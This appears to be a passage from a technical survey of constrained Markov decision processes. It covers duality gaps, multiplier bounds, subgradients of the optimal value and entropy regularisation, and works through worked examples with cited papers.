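The numerator is the difference between the optimal reward and the reward of $\bar\pi$, and the denominator is the slack of $\bar\pi$. With several costs, Müller and colleagues bound the sum of the multipliers in the same way, using the smallest slack.

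With a budget of 2, always going medium earns $22/3-6=4/3$ less than the optimal policy and has a slack of 1, so the bound is $4/3$, which is the true multiplier. The bound is exact whenever $\bar\pi$ is a best response to $\lambda^*$, as medium is here. Always going slow gives a bound of $11/3$. An agent that goes fast 49% of the time and slow otherwise earns 4.9 with a slack of 0.04, and its bound is about 61. A policy that earns little and barely meets the budget therefore gives a loose bound.

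An algorithm that searches for the multiplier can use the bound to limit the search. The optimal reward $J^*(b)$ is unknown, but any upper limit on the reward can replace it. Rozada and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy with slack $\xi$, so they search only between 0 and $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. Müller and colleagues require more, because their algorithm must be given a strictly feasible policy and the size of its slack. They argue that this is often realistic. For example, if a race car must stay on the track, a policy that stays well inside the boundaries is enough, even if it drives slowly.

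With infinitely many actions, an optimal multiplier may not exist when the Slater condition fails. Suppose an agent chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 at every step, with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$. For a budget $0<b<1$, the best reward is $\sqrt b$ and the optimal multiplier is $1/(2\sqrt b)$, which grows without limit as $b$ approaches 0. At $b=0$, no policy is strictly feasible, so the Slater condition fails. The best constrained reward is then 0, and the dual function is $1/(4\lambda)$ for $\lambda\ge 1/2$. This approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the duality gap is zero but no optimal multiplier exists.

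*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* states that a convex problem has zero duality gap exactly when $J^*$ does not jump upwards as soon as the budget increases, and that strict feasibility (the Slater condition) is a simple way to guarantee this. *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control* (2025) studies a controller that chooses when to act on a system. The paper reduces the problem to a constrained MDP with a general state space, then uses the Slater condition to prove that there is no gap and that the dual problem has a solution.

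## Constrained problems in which a duality gap remains

The proof that a CMDP has zero duality gap requires that the cost–reward pairs attained by policies form a convex set and that some policy meets the budget. Convexity can fail when the agent cannot randomise, when a neural network cannot represent every policy, or when the constraints are not ordinary expected costs in one known environment. A graph of reward against cost shows the size of the resulting gap.

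For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the dual function is the maximum over policies of a linear function of cost and reward. Because the function is linear, its maximum over the policies' (cost, reward) points equals its maximum over their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. If some policy is strictly feasible, the lowest dual value is therefore the highest reward within the budget anywhere in the hull, even if no policy attains it. The duality gap is the difference between that reward and the highest reward that a feasible policy attains.

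### Deterministic policies

In the example with three speeds and a budget of 2, the deterministic policies give only three points, (0, 0), (1, 6) and (4, 10). Their hull is the whole triangle, so the lowest dual value is still $22/3$. The best feasible deterministic policy is medium, which earns 6, so the gap is $22/3-6=4/3$.

Banning randomisation also makes feasibility hard to check. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete and asks whether a directed graph has a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once. The reduction turns a graph with $N$ vertices into a decision problem whose states are the vertices and whose actions are the outgoing edges. The agent starts at a vertex $s_0$ and incurs a cost of 1 each time it leaves $s_0$. A deterministic policy either returns to $s_0$ every $m$ steps, for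 some $m\le N$, or never returns. Its total discounted cost is $1/(1-\gamma^m)$ in the first case and 1 in the second.

Adding two constraints, an upper and a lower limit, forces the total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. The upper limit rules out loops shorter than $N$, and the lower limit rules out policies that never return. A deterministic policy is then feasible only if its loop has length $N$, which makes the loop a Hamiltonian cycle. Randomisation removes this difficulty, because a coin toss between a short loop and a path that never returns can give the same total on average, and a linear programme can find such a policy.

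An agent that can count steps may not need to randomise. With $\gamma=1/2$, successive steps carry weights $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and so on. If the agent alternates between medium and fast, starting with medium, fast receives $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac13$ of the weight, the same as in the optimal mixture.

In continuous state spaces, randomness in the state can replace randomness in the policy. If a robot's position is uniformly distributed over an interval at every step, a deterministic policy can make it go fast a third of the time by doing so whenever it is in the first third of the interval. Rozada and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies, assuming that no single state ever has positive probability and that some deterministic policy is strictly feasible. A linear system with Gaussian noise meets the condition on states if its starting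 distribution does. Searching over deterministic policies remains difficult, and the guarantee for their algorithm needs further assumptions, including that a regularised action-value function is concave in the action.

### Policies that a neural network cannot represent

A network with parameters $\theta$ can produce only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call such a family $\epsilon$-universal if, for every policy, the family contains one whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state. Errors compound because a different action can lead to states that the original policy visits less often. If $E$ is the total difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, then $E\le\epsilon+\gamma E$, so $E\le\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

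Let $R$ and $C$ be the largest absolute values of the reward and cost in one step, and let $D_\theta$ be the dual function over the network's policies. On the per-step scale, their theorem is

$$J^*(b)\;\ge\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}D_\theta(\lambda)\;\ge\;J^*(b)-\big(R+\lambda_\epsilon C\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for the tighter budget $b-C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. (They state the bound for plain discounted sums, where the proof needs a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the printed version omits.)

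The same bound limits the duality gap, by a shadow-price argument. If we replace the optimal policy for the tighter budget with the nearest policy that the network can represent, the cost rises by at most $C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the new policy meets the original budget. Tightening the budget reduces the reward by at most $\lambda_\epsilon C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the replacement reduces it by at most $R\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ more. The best reward that the network's policies can achieve under the original budget is therefore within the stated distance of $J^*(b)$, and the restricted dual value lies between the two.

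The bound can be loose. In the example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, it allows a loss of about 1.5 out of 7.33. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the tighter budget would be −2, which no policy can meet, so the bound gives no guarantee.

In their grid world with two bridges, Paternain and colleagues made the policy coarser by forcing neighbouring cells to share one rule. The duality gap grew with the coarseness, and at the coarsest settings the agent did not learn a successful policy. They also point out that most networks in use are not universal in this sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A single bell curve cannot represent a choice between two well-separated speeds.

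Restricted function classes cause a different problem in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Some offline methods look for a saddle point of the linear programme's Lagrangian, in which the value function $V$ supplies the multipliers for the flow equations. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) shows that this approach can return a bad policy even if the function classes contain the optimal occupancy measure and the optimal value function. This can happen even without a budget.

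Suppose, as an extreme case, that the class of value functions contains only the optimal one, $V^*$. Any $d$ that puts weight only on optimal actions then maximises the Lagrangian, even if it violates the flow equations and puts no weight on some states that matter. The policy read off from $d$ can be arbitrary in those states. There is no duality gap, since all saddle points on the same domain have the same value, but the policy may still be poor.

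Earlier work removed the false saddle points by adding a regularisation term, but the amount of data it needed grew as $1/\varepsilon^4$ in the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$. Hong and Tewari instead require the function class to contain the value function of every stationary policy, which makes every saddle point optimal. Their algorithm for the constrained problem requires the same for action-value functions, and the amount of data it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. These assumptions are much stronger than requiring the class to contain the optimum, but the data need only cover the states and actions that an optimal policy visits.

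### Worst-case constraints under uncertain dynamics

A robust CMDP replaces the known transition probabilities with a set of possible models. Each policy's reward is its lowest expected reward over the set, and its cost is its highest expected cost. The two worst cases may come from different models. The Lagrangian then adds returns from different models, so it is no longer the return of one penalised reward in one model (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024, *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*).

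Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a counterexample with two states, here called home and away. At home the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 1/4 and 3/4. From away it always returns on the next step. It earns 1 for each step at home, but must spend at least $1/18$ of its discounted time away, with $\gamma=1/2$. (Their own numerical instance sets a threshold that no policy can reach, so the one here is lower.)

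If the agent tries to leave with probability $q$, the worst case for its reward is that attempts often succeed, and the worst case for the constraint is that they rarely do:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{8}{8+3q},\qquad \text{time away}=\frac{q}{8+q}.$$

The smallest feasible $q$ is $8/17$, which gives a reward of $17/20=0.85$. Another agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then either always tries to leave or never does. It spends exactly $1/18$ of its time away in the worst case and earns $19/22$, or about 0.864. In an ordinary CMDP, some stationary policy would have the same occupancy measure as this agent. Here a stationary policy needs $q=8/19$ to match the agent's reward in one model and $q=8/17$ to match its time away in the other, so no single $q$ matches both. The pairs of reward and time away that stationary policies can attain therefore form a curve that lies below the straight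 line between its ends. The dual value is $19/22$, and the gap over stationary policies is about 0.014.

The gap closes if the agent may toss the coin and remember the result. In general, the worst case of a mixture is never worse than the average of its policies' worst cases, so including all such mixtures in the policy set restores the concavity that the proof needs. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that proved strong duality for a different set of policies. They add that a positive gap does not by itself stop a primal-dual algorithm from converging.

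Even when the duality gap is zero, the best response can be hard to find. Kitamura and colleagues construct a problem with two models in which a change of policy improves the objective in one and worsens the constraint in the other. The gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel at a policy that is only locally optimal, and for some budgets this happens at the optimal multiplier.

Their alternative, the epigraph form, avoids the sum. For a target reward $y$, and with both returns at their worst-case values, it asks whether

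$$\min_\pi\,\max\big\{\,y-J_r(\pi),\;J_c(\pi)-b\,\big\}\le 0 .$$

The answer is yes exactly when some policy reaches $y$ within the budget. Bisection over $y$ finds the highest such target, which is 0.85 in the example above. For each $y$, the policy-gradient step follows the larger of the two shortfalls, so opposing gradients cannot cancel. The method provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of worst-case policy evaluations it needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

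Ma and colleagues also drop the multipliers. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), reduces the violation of a constraint whenever it exceeds a tolerance. If all constraints hold but the reward is below the best recorded so far, it improves the reward. If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and updates the reward target. After $T$ steps, the expected loss of reward is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest distance between two models in the set. More training does not remove the second term. Ma and colleagues added this term after an open review exposed an error in the first version of the proof, and they acknowledge that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should have a similar bound.

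In a grid world, RRPO learned a long safe route, while a non-robust method took a short one that is dangerous on slippery ground. This experiment tests the value of planning for the worst case. An experiment on a simulated running robot with an energy limit tests more directly the value of doing without multipliers. There, RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual method.

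### Costs with different discount factors

When the reward and the cost have different discount factors, each return is linear in its own occupancy measure. Suppose a coin toss at the start selects one of two policies. A stationary policy that reproduces the resulting occupancy measure under one discount factor generally does not reproduce it under the other. For example, if an agent's only choice is the probability of leaving a room for good at each step, its pairs of returns lie on a curve, not on the line segment between the curve's endpoints.

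The penalised problem also changes, because the weight of cost relative to reward shifts over time. In the example with three speeds, suppose the discount factor is 0.5 for the reward and 0.9 for the cost. No stationary policy within the budget earns more than $22/3$. An agent that goes fast for three steps and medium from then on earns 9.5 at a cost of about 1.81. The first three steps carry 87.5% of the discount weight for the reward but only about 27% of the weight for the cost.

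In its discussion of stationary policies, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints that all have different discount factors. A designer can avoid the problem by using one discount factor throughout, or by cutting the process off after a fixed number of steps and including the step number in the state. In the second case, every return is linear in the probabilities of the state-action pairs at each step, so linear programming applies again, but with many more unknowns.

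### Limits on tail risk

A limit on the mean allows rare large costs if they are offset elsewhere. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\beta$ is the average over the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply it to the cost of a single step drawn from the occupancy measure. It can be written as

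$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(d)=\min_t\; d\cdot c_t,\qquad c_t(s,a)=t+\frac{\max(0,\,c(s,a)-t)}{\beta}.$$

This is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave in $d$, and mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. In the example with three speeds, let $\beta=1/2$, so that the constraint limits the average cost of the costliest half of steps to at most 2.

| Agent | Fast | Medium | Slow | Mean cost of the costliest half |
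|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 2 |
| Second | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss between them | 5/24 | 10/24 | 9/24 | 2.25 |

The second agent is the best feasible one and earns $20/3$. The new constraint does not change the ordinary dual function, because for each $\lambda$ the Lagrangian is maximized at a single speed, where the cost is constant and its CVaR equals its mean. The dual value is therefore still $22/3$, and the gap is $2/3$.

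Lee and colleagues keep the search over $t$ outside the dual problem. For a fixed $t$, the limit $d\cdot c_t\le b$ is an ordinary budget with a changed cost, so the gap is zero under the Slater condition:

$$\max_t\;\Big[\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_{c_t}(\pi)-b\big)\Big].$$

The paper calls this parameterised strong duality. In the example, the best value is $t=1$, where the three costs become 7, 1 and 1. The dual function is $\max(10-5\lambda,\;6+\lambda,\;\lambda)$, whose minimum is $20/3$, as expected. The Slater condition must hold for every $t$ in some interval around the best one (a convex set if there are several constraints). The outer search over $t$ is still needed, and the problem is not jointly convex in $d$ and $t$. The method also covers a risk-averse objective and a wider family of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents.

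This limit applies to high-cost steps rather than high-cost runs, so randomising once at the start is equivalent to randomising at every step, as it is under a limit on the mean. Lee and colleagues note that, for earlier methods that limit the tail of a run's total cost, nobody has shown that the Lagrangian problem is equivalent to the original.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

With a budget of −1 in the example, no policy is feasible, because costs are never negative. The dual function becomes

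$$D(\lambda)=\max(10-5\lambda,\;6-2\lambda,\;-\lambda).$$

Above $\lambda=6$, the dual function equals $-\lambda$ and decreases without bound, so no optimal multiplier exists. An algorithm that raises the multiplier in proportion to the overspend will raise it forever, because even a policy that always goes slow overspends by 1. Once the multiplier exceeds 6, the policy also earns no reward.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the budget along with the policy. It may add an amount $z$ to the budget, for a price $h(z)$ that the designer sets:

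$$\max_{\pi,\;z}\; J_r(\pi)-h(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b+z .$$

The penalty $h$ is convex and increases with the relaxation $z$. At the solution, called a resilient equilibrium, the marginal penalty $h'(z)$ equals an optimal multiplier for the relaxed budget. Relaxing the budget slightly more would then increase the penalty by at least as much as it increased the reward. Strong duality now requires strict feasibility only for some relaxed budget.

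Suppose $h(z)=z^2$ with $z\ge0$. Maximising over $z$ adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the dual function, which keeps it from decreasing indefinitely. Its minimum is 2, at $\lambda=4$. The corresponding relaxation, $z=2$, raises the budget from −1 to 1. The agent then always goes medium, which earns a reward of 6 and incurs a penalty of $h(2)=4$.

With the smaller penalty $h(z)=z^2/4$, the relaxed budget would be $5/3$ instead of 1. The designer therefore still has to decide how much reward justifies a given violation of the budget, a choice that a fixed budget was meant to avoid.

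## Subgradients of the optimal value when the reward varies

To minimise the dual function $D$, we need its slope. $D(\lambda)$ depends on the multiplier only through the term $\lambda b$ and the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$, so we only need to know how the best attainable return changes with the reward. If the reward on one state-action pair rises slightly, the best return rises by that amount times the share of time an optimal policy spends on the pair. The optimal policy may also change, but that has no first-order effect on the best return.

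### The optimal value is convex in the reward

Keep the states, transitions and starting distribution fixed, and treat the reward as a vector $r$ with one entry per state-action pair. The optimal value is

$$V^*(r)=\max_{d\in K}\; d\cdot r .$$

For a fixed occupancy measure $d$, the return $d\cdot r$ is linear in $r$. The optimal value $V^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions over $d$, so it is convex in $r$. In the example with three speeds, $V^*$ is the largest of the three rewards.

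Let $d$ be the occupancy measure of a best-response policy for $r$. If the reward changes to $r'$, the agent can still follow that policy, so

$$V^*(r')\;\ge\; d\cdot r'\;=\;V^*(r)+d\cdot(r'-r).$$

This is the definition of a subgradient, so $d$ is a subgradient of $V^*$ at $r$.

There are no other subgradients. Suppose $g$ is a subgradient at $r$. Setting $r'=0$ in the definition gives $g\cdot r\ge V^*(r)$, and setting $r'=2r$ gives $g\cdot r\le V^*(r)$, so the two are equal. The definition then reduces to $V^*(r')\ge g\cdot r'$ for every $r'$. If $g$ were outside $K$, a plane would separate it from $K$, which means that some reward $r'$ would make $g\cdot r'$ larger than $d\cdot r'$ for every $d$ in $K$. This contradicts the inequality, so $g$ is an occupancy measure, and it attains the optimal value. The full set of subgradients is therefore

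$$\partial V^*(r)=\{\,d\in K:\; d\cdot r=V^*(r)\,\}.$$

A convex function is differentiable wherever it has only one subgradient. So $V^*$ has a kink at $r$ exactly when policies with different occupancy measures tie for the best return. Optimal policies that differ only in states they never visit don't cause a kink, because they share an occupancy measure.

We can also fix the occupancy measure $d$ and ask which rewards make it optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of these rewards as a cone, known as the normal cone of $K$ at $d$. $V^*$ is linear within the cone of each deterministic policy and has kinks where cones meet. In the example, the cone for medium contains every reward vector in which medium's entry is at least as large as the other two. As $\lambda$ rises from 0, the penalised reward moves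 in a straight line from the cone for fast into the cone for medium at $\lambda=4/3$, then into the cone for slow at $\lambda=6$.

### Danskin's theorem

The subgradient formula ignores the change in the optimal policy. John Danskin's theorem of 1967 explains why this is correct for a large class of maximisation problems. Let

$$f(x)=\max_{z\in Z}\;\varphi(x,z),$$

where $Z$ is closed and bounded, and $\varphi$ and its gradient in $x$ are continuous. If $\varphi(x,\cdot)$ has a unique maximiser $z^*$, then $f$ is differentiable at $x$ and

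$$\nabla f(x)=\nabla_x\varphi(x,z^*),$$

with $z^*$ held fixed while differentiating. If there are several maximisers, the rate of change of $f$ in a direction $u$ is the largest value of $\nabla_x\varphi(x,z)\cdot u$ among them. If $\varphi$ is also convex in $x$, the subgradients of $f$ are the gradients $\nabla_x\varphi(x,z)$ at the maximisers, together with all their weighted averages.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof for the smooth case. If the maximiser $z^*(x)$ lies in the interior of $Z$ and is differentiable, the chain rule gives

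$$\nabla f(x)=\nabla_x\varphi+\nabla_z\varphi\cdot\frac{dz^*}{dx}.$$

At an interior maximum $\nabla_z\varphi=0$, so the second term vanishes. The post points out that the Lagrangian of a CMDP does not meet these conditions, because best responses are typically at a corner of $K$ and jump to another corner as the reward changes.

A different argument covers this case. Let $d$ be optimal for $r$ and $d'$ for $r'$. The extra return from switching to the new optimal policy satisfies

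$$0\;\le\; V^*(r')-d\cdot r'\;\le\;(d'-d)\cdot(r'-r).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the return of $d$ under $r$ is at least that of $d'$. The bound is the change in occupancy multiplied by the change in reward. If $d$ is the only optimum at $r$, both factors go to zero as $r'$ approaches $r$, so the extra return shrinks faster than the change in reward.

The earlier example, in which an agent chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$, provides a numerical check. At $\lambda=1$ the best choice is $x=1/2$, which has a penalised reward of 0.25. If $\lambda$ rises to 1.1, keeping $x=1/2$ gives 0.225, while the new best choice, about 0.455, gives 0.2273, so adjusting the policy gains only 0.0023. If $\lambda$ rises to 1.01 instead, adjusting gains 0.000025. Making the increase in $\lambda$ ten times smaller therefore makes the gain about ninety times smaller.

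The theorem applies only to the optimal value. In the example with three speeds, raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.4 lowers the best penalised reward from 4.8 to 4.6, but the cost of the best response falls from 4 to 1, entirely because the policy changes. Likewise, a designer who adjusts a reward so that the resulting policy scores well on some other measure must account for how the policy changes.

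### The slope of the dual function

The dual function can be written as $D(\lambda)=V^*(r-\lambda c)+\lambda b$. If $d$ is optimal for the penalised reward, the chain rule multiplies it by the derivative of $r-\lambda c$, which is $-c$, and the term $\lambda b$ adds $b$. Since $d\cdot c=J_c(\pi)$,

$$\partial D(\lambda)=\{\,b-J_c(\pi):\;\pi\text{ is a best response to }\lambda\,\}.$$

The chain rule gives every subgradient because $V^*$ is finite for every reward and the penalised reward is affine in $\lambda$. With several costs, a subgradient is a vector with entries $b_i-J_{c_i}(\pi)$, all computed from the same policy $\pi$.

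The slope of $D$ is therefore the budget minus the best response's cost. If that policy exceeds the budget, the slope is negative, and a larger multiplier would lower $D$. Descent algorithms for the multiplier rely on computing this slope by training a policy on the penalised reward and measuring its cost, without differentiating through the training.

In the example with a budget of 2, the slope of $D$ jumps from −2 to 1 at $\lambda=4/3$. At that point, going fast with probability $p$ and medium otherwise is a best response for every $p$. This policy has cost $1+3p$, so it gives the subgradient $1-3p$, which ranges over $[-2,1]$ as $p$ varies from 0 to 1. The interval contains 0, which confirms that $4/3$ minimises $D$. The subgradient is 0 when $p=1/3$, and the policy with this $p$ is the constrained optimum.

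Complementary slackness can therefore be used to test whether a multiplier minimises $D$. A positive multiplier does exactly when some best response to it uses the whole budget, and a multiplier of 0 does exactly when some best response to it is feasible.

With finitely many states and actions, the minimum of $D$ is at a kink whenever every optimal policy for the CMDP randomises. Such a policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, all of which must be best responses to $\lambda^*$. If they all had the same costs, they would also have the same reward, so each would be a deterministic optimal policy. Their costs therefore differ, so $D$ has more than one subgradient at $\lambda^*$.

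*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this tie with rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, but only the uniform strategy still does so if the opponent adapts. Likewise, of all the policies that tie at $\lambda=4/3$, only the mixture with one third fast keeps its Lagrangian value when the multiplier changes, because its subgradient is 0. A solver that always returns a deterministic policy will report a slope of −2 or 1 at this point rather than 0.

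### Rewards with adjustable parameters

Designers and learning algorithms often describe a reward by parameters instead of listing every entry. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards of the form

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a),$$

where the features $\phi(s,a)$ may be hand-designed reward terms or the outputs of a pretrained model. Because $r_\theta$ is linear in $\theta$, the optimal value is convex in $\theta$. Its subgradients are the average features of optimal policies,

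$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The penalised reward has the same form, apart from the fixed term $r$, with the multipliers as parameters and the negative costs as features.

If a neural network computes the reward, $r_\theta$ is no longer linear in $\theta$, and $V^*(r_\theta)$ need not be convex. The chain rule still gives the vector

$$g=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a).$$

If $r_\theta$ is smooth and the optimal occupancy measure is unique, $g$ is the ordinary gradient, since that part of Danskin's theorem does not need convexity. If several occupancy measures are optimal, their vectors $g$ form the Clarke generalised gradient, the set of all weighted averages of limits of gradients at nearby points.

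However, $g$ no longer gives a lower bound on $V^*$ away from the current parameters. Suppose the reward for going fast is $10-\theta^2$, while medium and slow still earn 6 and 0. Then $V^*=\max(10-\theta^2,\,6)$, which has slope 0 at $\theta=0$. This point is the maximum of $V^*$, whereas a point with slope 0 on a convex function is a minimum.

Even when the reward is linear in its parameters, convexity helps only with minimising $V^*$. Over a convex set of rewards, every local minimum is global, and any point with a zero subgradient is a global minimum. The dual problem is a convex minimisation of this kind, as is a standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the loss in that method is convex because it is the optimal value minus the demonstrator's return, which is linear in the reward.

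Maximising a convex function is harder because a search can stop at a local maximum. For example, when maximising $D$ over $\lambda$ between 0 and 7, going uphill from $\lambda=1$ leads to $\lambda=0$, where $D=10$, but starting from $\lambda=2$ leads to $\lambda=7$, where $D=14$. Subgradients do not show that the first answer is worse, because they only give lower bounds on $D$ elsewhere. An exact method is to find, for each deterministic policy, the permitted reward that maximises its return. If linear inequalities define the permitted rewards, each of these problems is a linear programme, but there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies.

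### Approximate best responses

A learning algorithm rarely finds an exact best response, and a small error in return can produce a large error in slope. At $\lambda=1.2$, going fast has a penalised reward of 5.2 and going medium has 4.8, so a learner that stops within 0.4 of the optimum may choose medium. The slope computed from medium is 1, but the true slope is −2. An algorithm that used the computed slope would lower the multiplier, although the minimum is at a higher value, $4/3$.

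The slope from medium still carries information. It belongs to the line $6+\lambda$, which never rises above the graph of $D$ and passes 0.4 below it at $\lambda=1.2$. A number $g$ is an $\varepsilon$-subgradient of $D$ at $\lambda$ if

$$D(\lambda')\;\ge\; D(\lambda)+g\,(\lambda'-\lambda)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\lambda'\ge0 .$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the usual definition. Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, use a lemma from Boris Polyak's 1987 textbook to show that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best Lagrangian value gives an $\varepsilon$-subgradient. The proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be such a policy. Then

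$$D(\lambda')\;\ge\;L(\tilde\pi,\lambda')=L(\tilde\pi,\lambda)+(\lambda'-\lambda)\big(b-J_c(\tilde\pi)\big)\;\ge\;D(\lambda)-\varepsilon+(\lambda'-\lambda)\big(b-J_c(\tilde\pi)\big).$$

To see how far such a slope can mislead, set $\lambda'=\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ minimises $D$, and rearrange:

$$g\,(\lambda-\lambda^*)\;\ge\;D(\lambda)-D(\lambda^*)-\varepsilon .$$

If $D(\lambda)$ is more than $\varepsilon$ above its minimum, the right-hand side is positive. The slope $g$ then has the same sign as $\lambda-\lambda^*$, so a step against it moves $\lambda$ towards the minimum. At $\lambda=1.2$, $D$ is 7.6, only 0.27 above its minimum, so with a tolerance of 0.4, $g$ can have the wrong sign. At $\lambda=1$, $D$ is 0.67 above its minimum, and every policy within 0.4 of the best response gives a slope between −2 and −0.8.

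An algorithm can therefore still get close to the minimum of $D$ when every best response has an error of $\varepsilon$. Gladin and colleagues use a search method in which these errors do not accumulate, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ adds only $\varepsilon$ to the final error in $D$. In practice, the cost of $\tilde\pi$ is also an estimate from a finite number of runs. If the estimate is off by at most $e$ and the search considers only multipliers between 0 and $B$, the computed slope is still an $(\varepsilon+Be)$-subgradient on that range.

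Similarly, the $\varepsilon$-subgradients of $V^*$ at $r$ are exactly the occupancy measures whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Kim and colleagues use this set to describe demonstrators whose return falls short of the best by at most a known amount.

However, the best response can be a bad policy even when the value of $D$ is almost exactly optimal. Just below $\lambda=4/3$, for example, the best response uses twice the budget.

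### Smoothing the dual function with entropy

Entropy regularisation removes the kinks by paying the agent a bonus for random behaviour. In state $s$, the entropy of a policy is $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and $\log|A|$ if all actions are equally likely. Let $H(\pi)$ be the discounted average of this entropy over a run, on the same per-step scale as the returns. The regularised dual function, with a weight $\tau>0$ on the bonus, is

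$$D_\tau(\lambda)=\max_\pi\;\big\{L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau H(\pi)\big\}.$$

The maximising occupancy measure is now unique. All policies start from the same distribution, so two different occupancy measures must come from policies with different action probabilities in some state that both visit. Averaging the two measures mixes those probabilities and gives more entropy than the average of the two entropies, so entropy is strictly concave on $K$. The Lagrangian is linear on $K$, so its sum with the entropy is strictly concave and has only one maximiser.

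Danskin's theorem then makes $D_\tau$ differentiable. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* and Gladin and colleagues both derive its gradient this way. With costs and budgets in place of their utilities and thresholds, it is

$$D_\tau'(\lambda)=b-J_c(\pi_{\lambda,\tau}),$$

where $\pi_{\lambda,\tau}$ is the regularised best response. The entropy bonus does not appear in the gradient because it does not depend on $\lambda$ when the policy is held fixed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the regularised optimal value is also differentiable in the reward when states and actions are continuous, for problems with a fixed number of steps.

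The regularised best response chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi_{\lambda,\tau}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of penalised rewards and later entropy bonuses after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the example there is only one state, and the future is the same whichever speed the agent picks, so the formula simplifies to $\exp\big((r_a-\lambda c_a)/\tau\big)$ for each speed $a$. The dual function becomes

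$$D_\tau(\lambda)=2\lambda+\tau\log\!\Big(e^{(10-4\lambda)/\tau}+e^{(6-\lambda)/\tau}+1\Big).$$

The next table gives its minimiser and the corresponding policy for four values of $\tau$. Each policy has a cost of exactly 2, and the row for $\tau=0$ gives the constrained optimum without regularisation.

| $\tau$ | Best multiplier | Fast | Medium | Slow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 7.333 |
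| 0.5 | 1.449 | 0.333 | 0.667 | below 0.001 | 7.333 |
| 1 | 1.557 | 0.336 | 0.656 | 0.008 | 7.297 |
| 3 | 1.643 | 0.373 | 0.508 | 0.119 | 6.778 |

With $\tau=1$, the multiplier rises from 1.33 to about 1.56, while the reward falls only from 7.33 to about 7.30. The multiplier has to rise because at $\lambda=4/3$ the penalised rewards for fast and medium are equal, so the agent picks them equally often, at an expected cost of about 2.49. For medium to be roughly twice as likely as fast, its penalised reward must be higher by about $\tau\log2$. The reward falls only because the agent occasionally picks slow, which it would never do without the bonus.

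A general bound on the loss follows from comparing two feasible policies. Assume the Slater condition, so that the regularised problem also has no duality gap. Let $\pi_\tau$ be its constrained optimum and $\pi^*$ the original one. Since $\pi^*$ is feasible in both problems, $J_r(\pi_\tau)+\tau H(\pi_\tau)\ge J_r(\pi^*)+\tau H(\pi^*)$, and therefore

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_\tau)\;\le\;\tau\big(H(\pi_\tau)-H(\pi^*)\big)\;\le\;\tau\log|A| .$$

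The entropy bonus also raises the dual function by at most $\tau\log|A|$ at any multiplier. Gladin and colleagues measure returns as unnormalized discounted sums, so their bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau=1$ in the example, the last bound on the lost reward is 1.10, while the actual loss is 0.04.

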